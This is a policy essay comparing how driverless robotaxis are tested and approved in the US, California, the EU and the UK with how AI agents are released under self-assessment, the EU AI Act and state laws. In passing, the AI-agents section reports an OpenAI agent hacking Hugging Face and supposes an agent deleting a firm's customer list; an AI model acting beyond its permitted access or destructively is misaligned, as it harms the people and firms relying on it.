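| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human drivers in the same cities, by type of crash | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries | Waymo employees |
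| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Swiss Re's claims data, covering 200 billion miles | 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |

These effects are large, and they appear in two different kinds of record. In the 2025 study, Waymo's cars did not perform significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash. The figure for serious injuries is based on little data, though. Waymo had two such crashes, compared with about 13 predicted by the human benchmark, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 99%.

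Waymo employees wrote or helped to write all three. Waymo publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the arithmetic, but they have to trust the mileage. Peer review can catch errors of method, but it can't catch a wrong mileage total. Waymo would be taking a serious risk if it misstated its crashes, though, because filing a false report with NHTSA is a crime, and Cruise was charged over one.

A more technical objection concerns the human injury rate, which the researchers raised to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Some correction is fair, because Waymo reports nearly everything while people do not report every minor crash to the police. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.20 of the human rate to 0.20 ÷ 0.68, or 0.29. The reduction would shrink from 80% to 71%, which is still large. The researchers made no such correction for serious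 injuries.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Swiss Re compared them with recent models that have modern safety features, and the reductions were nearly the same, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Neither objection seems strong enough to reverse the result. The better reason for caution is that the miles were driven in cities with mild weather and mostly on ordinary streets, before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025.

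Researchers without mileage data can do much less. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but were about five times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely to crash while turning. This method can suggest where the software has trouble, but it cannot show how often a car crashes per mile, which a regulator would need to know.

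The studies also cover only Waymo. They are decent evidence that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver in the places Waymo serves, but they don't show how safe the Cybercab or the Zoox robotaxi is, because those use different software.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the outcome people most fear from driverless cars and the hardest to measure, because human drivers cause them so rarely. Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, analyzed this problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016), starting from the US rate at the time of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

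If a fleet's true fatality rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is about e^(−rm). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, that chance must be no more than 5%, so *rm* must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. The fleet must therefore drive far enough without a death that human drivers would have been expected to cause three. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles.

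How long this takes depends on the size of the fleet. The table assumes that each car drives 50,000 miles a year. Zoox had 105 cars when it won its exemption, which allows it to build 2,500 a year for two years.

| Fleet | Miles per year | Time to reach 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 105 cars | 5.25 million | 52 years |
| 2,500 cars | 125 million | 2.2 years |
| 2,500 cars in the first year, 5,000 in the second | 125 million, then 250 million | 1.6 years |
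| The same quota, with cars joining evenly through each year | 62.5 million, then 187.5 million | 2.1 years |

The full quota could therefore produce the evidence in about two years, but only if the factory delivers early. The assumed mileage is probably too high as well. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and Waymo's recall that December covered 3,067 vehicles, which implies roughly 34,000 miles per vehicle a year. At that rate, 105 cars would need 77 years to produce the evidence.

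The national fatality rate has changed since 2016, but not enough to affect the estimates much. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. The 2024 rate lowers the required distance to 250 million miles, which would take 105 cars 48 years. The 2025 rate raises it to 283 million miles, or 54 years. With the full quota available from the start of each year, either distance would take about a year and a half.

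This is also the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles at the 2016 rate. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of reaching 275 million miles without a death. A fleet ten times safer would do so about 74% of the time, so even a very safe fleet can fail the test by chance.

Waymo has driven enough miles, or nearly enough. NHTSA reported that its system passed 100 million in July 2025. At two million a week it would have reached about 240 million by December 2026, and its fleet has grown since July 2025. But the simple calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the figures for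 human drivers also include cars that did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to treat both the same way.

Injury rates can be assessed much sooner than death rates because injuries are far more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate for deaths. The same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles for injuries, which 105 cars would cover in about nine months. That is why 7.1 million miles were enough for the Waymo studies to reach firm conclusions about injuries, but too few for any useful conclusion about deaths.

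Using injuries as a stand-in for deaths assumes that a system that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. For human drivers the two are linked through speed, alcohol and inattention. That link may not hold for software, which might be excellent at avoiding the low-speed collisions that cause many of the injuries and still make a rare, deadly mistake on a freeway. The assumption seems reasonable for city streets and weaker for faster roads.

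### Recalls that arrive over the air

Carmakers traditionally recall a car by asking its owner to bring it to a dealer. A robotaxi company changes the software remotely, often before it files the recall with NHTSA. The filing still puts a description of the defect on the public record, which NHTSA can check the repair against.

Some recalls follow a single event. Transport Topics reported that Zoox issued its July 2026 recall after one car struggled to get through heavy smoke. When a company owns every car and can see what each one does, it should issue a recall without waiting for similar incidents to accumulate.

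Waymo's two recalls that spring were less complete. In May the company recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The recall report by Waymo (2026) covers systems produced since March 2022, so the flaw may have existed for up to four years. In June it recalled 3,871 systems because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Notices by NHTSA (2026) and NHTSA (2026) state that Waymo was still developing the permanent repair in both cases. In the meantime it changed where or how the cars operated.

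Restricting the operating domain is a good interim measure, and only a fleet owner can impose it in a day. But because a recall can consist of such a restriction, recalled cars have not necessarily been repaired. A reader would need to find out later whether the software had improved or the cars were only avoiding the problem.

Waymo's school bus recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair worked. State laws require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In some cases Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while children might still be crossing. A video from Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025. The agency reasoned that because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, other incidents had very probably already happened.

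Waymo updated the software on November 17 and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. According to Axios, the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after the update. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was solved. Waymo filed the recall on December 10. The NTSB is investigating the earlier Austin incidents and another there on January 12.

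On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the update, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported. The update therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but we can't tell whether the problem became rarer, because almost a full year passed between the update and the query, with a busy fleet and many school days, and NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). To tell whether the update helped, NHTSA would need the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus before and after the update, and how often it drove on. Waymo's logs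 presumably contain both.

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That ratio, equivalent to a 92% reduction, is consistent with Waymo's published studies. A system may be much safer than people overall and still repeat a specific mistake that almost any licensed driver knows to avoid.

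The petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones relies on evidence from the public. NHTSA (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries among an estimated 1,000 cars. These reports do not show how often this happens. Tesla could probably find out quickly by comparing its cars' recorded speeds with a map of school zones.

Each of these faults came to light because somebody happened to see it, and the crash-reporting order would never have caught the behavior described in the school bus and school zone complaints. NHTSA's planned rule on automated driving may help, since the Office of Management and Budget lists metrics to "predict and to track safety outcomes" among the rule's aims. If those metrics included traffic violations per mile, outsiders wouldn't have to rely on videos.

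### Rare failures and new software

A failure that happens once in every 50 million miles would occur about once in ten years in a fleet of 105 cars, and the fleet would have a 90% chance of going any given year without it. In a fleet of 5,000 cars, it would occur about five times a year. A company can therefore finish a small deployment with no failures and still not know about a fault that will appear within months in a larger fleet.

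The calculation also treats every mile as a separate trial, which suits human drivers better than software. Different people's mistakes are mostly unrelated, whereas every car in a robotaxi fleet may make the same mistake under the same conditions. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could handle a dark signal, but many of them sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time, and the backlog left cars stopped in the road. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles by then and had met plenty of broken traffic lights, but apparently not hundreds of them at once.

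Waymo's 56.7 million miles were driven by many versions of its software, and adding them together assumes that each version drives at least as well as the one before. That is usually a sensible assumption, because a company tests an update against past failures before releasing it. But updates can also introduce faults, and an average made up mostly of older miles would hide a fault in a new version.

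Waymo replaces its software too often to measure each version's death rate separately. At two million miles a week, a version drives eight million miles in four weeks. That is twice what the injury calculation requires, so a company of Waymo's size could notice within a month if an update made injuries much more frequent. But the calculation for deaths requires 275 million miles, which would take the fleet more than two and a half years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

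## Places that require approval before deployment

Crash reports and recalls come from cars that are already on public roads. California, the European Union and the United Kingdom have passed laws that require a company to satisfy officials about how its cars drive before it launches a driverless service. The laws differ in what the company has to show and in how much control officials keep afterwards.

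### California: one agency for driving, another for fares

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether its operator may charge passengers. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. Rules adopted on April 28, 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

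For cars, the mileage rule can catch only very dangerous systems. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.08 injuries over the two stages. A system ten times as dangerous would still have a 46% chance of finishing both stages without a reported injury.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the company's safety case. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover equipment faults, misjudgments by a system that is working as designed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The company signs its documents under penalty of perjury and pays a fee of $3,275. It must also certify that the car meets federal standards or show a federal exemption, so the state examines the driving and leaves the equipment to NHTSA.

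The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says the rules do not define this phrase. It also says the DMV will evaluate the substance of the safety cases and may bring in outside experts, which NHTSA does not do with the voluntary reports.

The Commission examines how the company looks after its passengers. Its passenger safety plan must explain, for example, how riders find the right car and reach staff, and what happens if a hostile person approaches. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of all four of Waymo's applications:

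| What Waymo asked for | Filed | Approved | Days from filing | Days from DMV approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 | No date given |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 | 50 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 | 63 |
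| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 | 266 |

In the latest case, San Diego's transit agency objected that stopped robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The Commission's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe driving, but the DMV had approved the expansion on November 21, a month before the power cut. The new evidence had some effect, since the staff later asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but neither agency directly answered the objection about the tracks in its decision.

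### What the permit allows officials to do later

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Two months later it suspended Cruise's permits because one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian. The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a safety driver. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

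The DMV used this power on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo from operating or testing on the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had just entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that the cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

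NHTSA had known about this fault since Waymo's recall in June. It would have had to build a defect case to force the cars off the freeways, but the DMV only had to find a hazard and restrict a permit. The episode is also evidence against requiring approval, because California had let Waymo onto the freeways before anyone knew its cars would drive into roadworks.

Smaller violations have weaker consequences. Since July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, but the Assembly paper found no specified penalty and no requirement that police send a copy. From 2028, local authorities can fine companies up to $10,000 for obstructing emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

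### The European Union: auditing the company as well as the car

In the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended type approval to fully automated vehicles, including robotaxis within a set area, vehicles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. A national authority audits the maker's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, controls design changes and monitors its vehicles in use. The authority also assesses the design, tests the vehicle on tracks and public roads, and checks whether the maker's simulations are credible.

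The European Commission said it went beyond performance requirements and tests because these systems are complex. NHTSA had come to a similar view of one-time tests in 2020.

The EU's benchmark is the absence of unreasonable risk. The maker proposes the criteria, and the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and an average speed of 30 mph, human drivers cause about one death every three million hours, so the EU figure is about three times as strict. A fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets the figure, which would take 1,500 cars running 12 hours a day more than four and a half years. No maker can have such a record when it first applies for approval, so the authority has to rely on the design, the simulations and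 the audit.

The EU lets fully automated vehicles skip some of the ordinary type-approval rules only if makers register no more than 1,500 of a type there each year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. A US exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles per maker.

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, and the amendment is in force. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes a shift from small series to mass production for cars that park themselves. The limit still applies to robotaxis that rely on the small-series scheme. After approval, makers must report safety-relevant incidents, and the authority can withdraw its approval. Member states still control where the vehicles may run, much as US states do.

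European services are only beginning. In June 2026 the news agency AFP described the coming trials as "seven years behind schedule" (*Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*, Digital Journal, 2026). By September, Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) was more optimistic. Thirty-nine city-led partnerships have told the European Commission that they are interested in running autonomous passenger services.

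### The United Kingdom: a careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most explicit about how well a car must drive. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall because of these vehicles. Ministers authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and they name a company that is responsible for how it drives.

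This benchmark is harder to meet than the average driver's record, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In the US, about 30% of road deaths involve a driver impaired by alcohol. As a rough adjustment, excluding those deaths lowers the human rate from 1.09 to about 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles. It also raises the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show it beats that rate, from 275 million miles to about 393 million. Excluding deaths from speeding and distraction would raise the distance further, but no database identifies which drivers were careful and competent, so officials will have to use judgment.

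After authorization, the government can fine the company, change the terms, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In June 2025 the government planned to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. On that timetable no company can yet hold a full authorization, so the benchmark has not yet been used.

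### The United Nations regulation

A UN forum in Geneva adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of June 22–26, 2026. It covers cars, buses, trucks and small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Approval authorities audit the maker's safety management, assess its safety case and test the vehicle. The maker then has to monitor its vehicles on the road and report problems.

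Makers benefit mainly because countries applying the regulation accept one another's approvals. New UN regulations take effect about six months after countries receive formal notice, unless too many of them object, so this one could not take effect before the end of December 2026. The United States voted for the regulation but has not joined the agreement on mutual approvals, because its makers certify their own vehicles.

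### How a safety case is built and judged

A safety case consists of a claim about safety, an argument for why the claim should hold, and evidence for each step of the argument. Engineers usually split a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars do not enter or block active emergency scenes often enough to create an unreasonable risk. Its argument might run as follows, with invented evidence:

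| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes an emergency scene | 600 recorded encounters, none missed | How many were at night, with flares or an officer's hand signals? |
| It stops short or takes another route | Track tests with parked fire engines | Can an ambulance get past the stopped car? |
| The fleet leaves an area that officials close | Drills in which the company sent the order within two minutes | What does a car do if it has lost its connection? |
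| Staff can move a car that gets stuck | Logs of calls answered within 30 seconds | How many cars could get stuck at once? |

California set the two-minute and 30-second limits. In the first row, 600 encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the car misses fewer than about one scene in 200. If the fleet meets ten scenes a day, it could still miss one every 20 days. The company then has to defend that rate as reasonable, or rely on the later steps to limit the harm.

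A reviewer is most useful when they find an assumption that nobody wrote down. The last row, for example, assumes that few cars need help at the same time. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. Accurate call logs from ordinary weeks could still have led a reviewer to the wrong conclusion.

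Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A robotaxi company with millions of safe miles could easily make the same mistake, and an outside reviewer is the obvious safeguard.

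### Driverless trucks and the BUILD America 250 Act

Congress has a proposal of this kind for trucks. In May 2026 Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act. The National Association of Counties describes it as a five-year, $580 billion renewal of federal transportation programs (NACo, 2026). Part of the draft would require a safety case for driverless trucks.

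The effect of such a clause depends on who can reject the safety case. If federal officials must accept it before a truck runs, the US would require approval before deployment for one class of vehicle. If the operator only has to keep it on file, the clause is closer to self-certification with better records.

In late August, the Truckload Carriers Association was still describing the measure as a bill (Guthrie, 2026, *Build America 250*). If Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Meanwhile, the Department of Transportation is preparing for driverless trucks to move beyond limited deployments (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

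In August the California DMV issued its first permits to test driverless truck technology, to Aurora and Kodiak. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the truck rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### The case for asking first

Where approval is required, someone outside the company examines the driving system before the public shares the road with it. At the federal level, Zoox went through a similar process only because its car lacked a pedal.

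Approval also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that its car is safe before it gets a permit. Without that requirement, NHTSA has to show that a car is defective. An applicant that gives vague answers gets no permit, but the voluntary reports contained phrases such as "as appropriate" because nobody could reject them for being vague.

### Delay, expertise and software updates

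Delay can hurt people if the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose a review keeps two million robotaxi miles a week off the road and people drive those miles instead, causing 77 injuries per 100 million miles. If the robotaxis would have caused 80% fewer, as Waymo's first large study found, the delay leads to about 1.2 extra injuries a week, or 35 over the 198 days of Waymo's latest Commission review. But this calculation assumes that the applicant is as safe as Waymo, which the review is supposed to check.

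Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge what they receive. The DMV mostly licenses people and registers vehicles. Before the new rules required companies to report stranded robotaxis, it learned of them only through social media and news reports, according to the Assembly paper. Outside experts can help, but many of the people who understand these systems work for the companies that build them. Because "unreasonable risk" is undefined, two competent reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

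The hardest problem is that software changes after approval. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require a new approval in California, including new areas, new road types, a new vehicle model and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A new version of the driving software is not on the list. A company can therefore replace most of what the DMV examined without applying again, as long as the car still runs in the same places and conditions.

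If software were added to the list, a company that updates its cars every few weeks would wait months for permission to fix a fault like the one involving school buses. The EU's audit is a better approach because it examines how the maker tests and releases changes, but it also relies on the company following its own process between audits.

### Why the comparison proves little about cause

Requiring approval does not by itself explain why Europe has few robotaxis and the US has thousands. California has the most demanding rules in the country, yet Waymo drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, which suggests that California also has the most automated driving. Texas requires a state authorization too, but its system is much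 lighter. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says that the department is unlikely to act on complaints that involve no risk of serious injury or death.

Other differences could explain these numbers. Waymo is based in California, which has large, wealthy cities and plenty of investors. American companies have also had far more money to spend on robotaxis than most European ones, and companies have their own reasons for choosing their first cities. Pony.ai lost its California driverless permit in 2021 after one of its cars hit a road sign, and it now operates in China. Opponents of approval requirements could count that as a service California lost, but Pony.ai also had a huge market in China.

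Waymo's good safety record is hard to credit to approval, because the company also operates in states that never examined its driving. Comparing its crash rates across states would not settle whether approval improved safety, because a decision in one state can change what the company does in others. After California closed its freeways to Waymo in November, the company also restricted its freeway service elsewhere.

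## How AI agents are released today: self-assessment, published reports and sandboxes

No US statute requires a developer to get a permit before releasing an AI agent, as California requires of robotaxi companies. Developers test their own agents and publish reports on them. A few governments also run sandboxes, in which a company can test a product while officials suspend some of the usual rules or penalties. The European Union has more written requirements than the US, but it will leave most companies to check their own compliance.

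### The EU's version of self-certification

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples including exam scoring, sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components in products such as surgical robots. The system's developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

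The Act sorts stand-alone high-risk uses into eight areas. Under the original wording in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider checks its own system in seven of them, including employment, education and policing, with no outside body involved. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of this procedure, called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. If the system passes these checks, the provider signs a declaration of conformity.

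An American carmaker certifies its own cars in much the same way, but it has to meet numerical limits, such as a stopping distance of 70 meters. The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the provider to work out what is appropriate for, for example, software that ranks job applicants.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. Its providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. When there are no such standards or specifications, the maker of a face recognition system must therefore use an assessor, while the maker of hiring software still assesses itself, against a vaguer text. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, and must consider how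 well self-assessment has worked when doing so.

A provider may also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though the use is on the list, for example because the software does only a narrow procedural task. It has to document its reasons. Tesla seems to have made a similar judgment about which car standards apply to the Cybercab, but the AI Act expressly allows providers to make theirs.

### Late standards and later dates

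Harmonised standards were meant to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed the first deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

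The delay is one reason that the EU postponed the high-risk rules, in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Step | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One published in October 2026, the rest in development |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
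| At least one sandbox running in each member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

The only finished standard covers quality management, so it helps with the first step of internal control but not with the harder step of judging whether the system itself is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. If they don't, a provider would sign its declaration based on its own reading of the Act and find out later whether the authorities agree.

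Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not cover many agents, because developers so often replace the models the agents run on.

### Where a general-purpose agent falls

The AI Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

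Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. An agent that books a meeting room is not high-risk, though it generally has to tell the people it writes to that they are dealing with a machine. If a manager then asks the same agent to rank forty job applicants, that use is high-risk, and someone has to take responsibility for it.

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put the responsibility mainly on the provider. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user defines the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT, because the user chooses each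 use.

The Act's text favours the Commission's reading, since it defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider". Oddly, though, this reading means two agents with identical abilities could be classified differently because one company wrote its sales material more carefully. And if the provider excludes hiring, a manager who uses the agent for hiring anyway may have changed its intended purpose. Under the Act, whoever does that can take on the provider's duties, so a firm with a dozen staff could become responsible for the technical documentation of a system it rents by the month. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

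A second set of rules applies to the model inside the agent. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding which models these rules cover. The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for these models. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of compliance.

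On August 2, 2026, EU officials gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that this came days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The EU's evaluation unit has a staff of 36. Where one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises both. It can inspect premises and impose fines.

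In November the Commission asked both companies for details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarizes an open letter from three think tanks and several researchers, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. Questions sent after an incident are a start, but like NHTSA's letters to Tesla, they go to a company that holds nearly all the evidence.

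### Agent standards in the United States

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical guidance but does not regulate, handles the work on standards for agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure agents against threats such as instructions that an attacker hides in a web page. In February, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support standards written by industry, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity center asked in a companion paper how an organization should identify an agent and limit what it may do on someone's behalf.

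Solving these problems would be useful, because a venue that receives a booking from an agent would like to know whose agent it is and whether it is allowed to spend the firm's money. But a developer could follow every protocol and still release an agent that deletes the firm's customer list while repairing its shop. The initiative's stated aims do not include a limit on how often an agent may make that kind of mistake, and compliance with NIST's guidance is voluntary.

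### System cards, frameworks and two state laws

Developers of leading models usually publish a system card with each release, describing the tests they ran, the dangerous abilities they looked for and the safeguards they added. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in December 2025.

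For years both documents were voluntary, like car developers' safety reports. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. Nobody outside the company could overrule that decision.

California's SB 53 made much of this compulsory from January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

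- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only its own staff use;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

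California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A car company could take its safety report offline and ignore it, but an AI developer in California now has to follow its framework or publish a revised one with a justification. However, nobody has to approve the framework, so a developer that promises little has little risk of being fined.

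New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments it largely follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

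Both laws address catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that wrongly pays a deposit or leaks one firm's customer records would do far less harm than that. The laws also regulate the developer of the model, but many agents are built on that model by other companies. A customer who reads the report California requires on a model may therefore learn little about how an agent behaves once another company has connected it to email, a browser and a bank account.

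### How much the developers disclose

Two research projects have scored what companies publish. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, released in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues chose 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business tools. They filled in 45 fields on each agent from public documents and gave the developers a chance to correct them. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, about 15%.

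The gaps were mostly about safety. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing on testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of agent behavior for only four of the 13 highly autonomous agents. In the first edition, about a fifth of the 67 agents had a published safety policy, but the researchers chose those agents differently, so the two editions don't show a trend.

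The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, covers the models that agents are built on. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data, its computing power and how people use its model. The average score fell to 40, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall is probably due to revised indicators and the addition of new companies.

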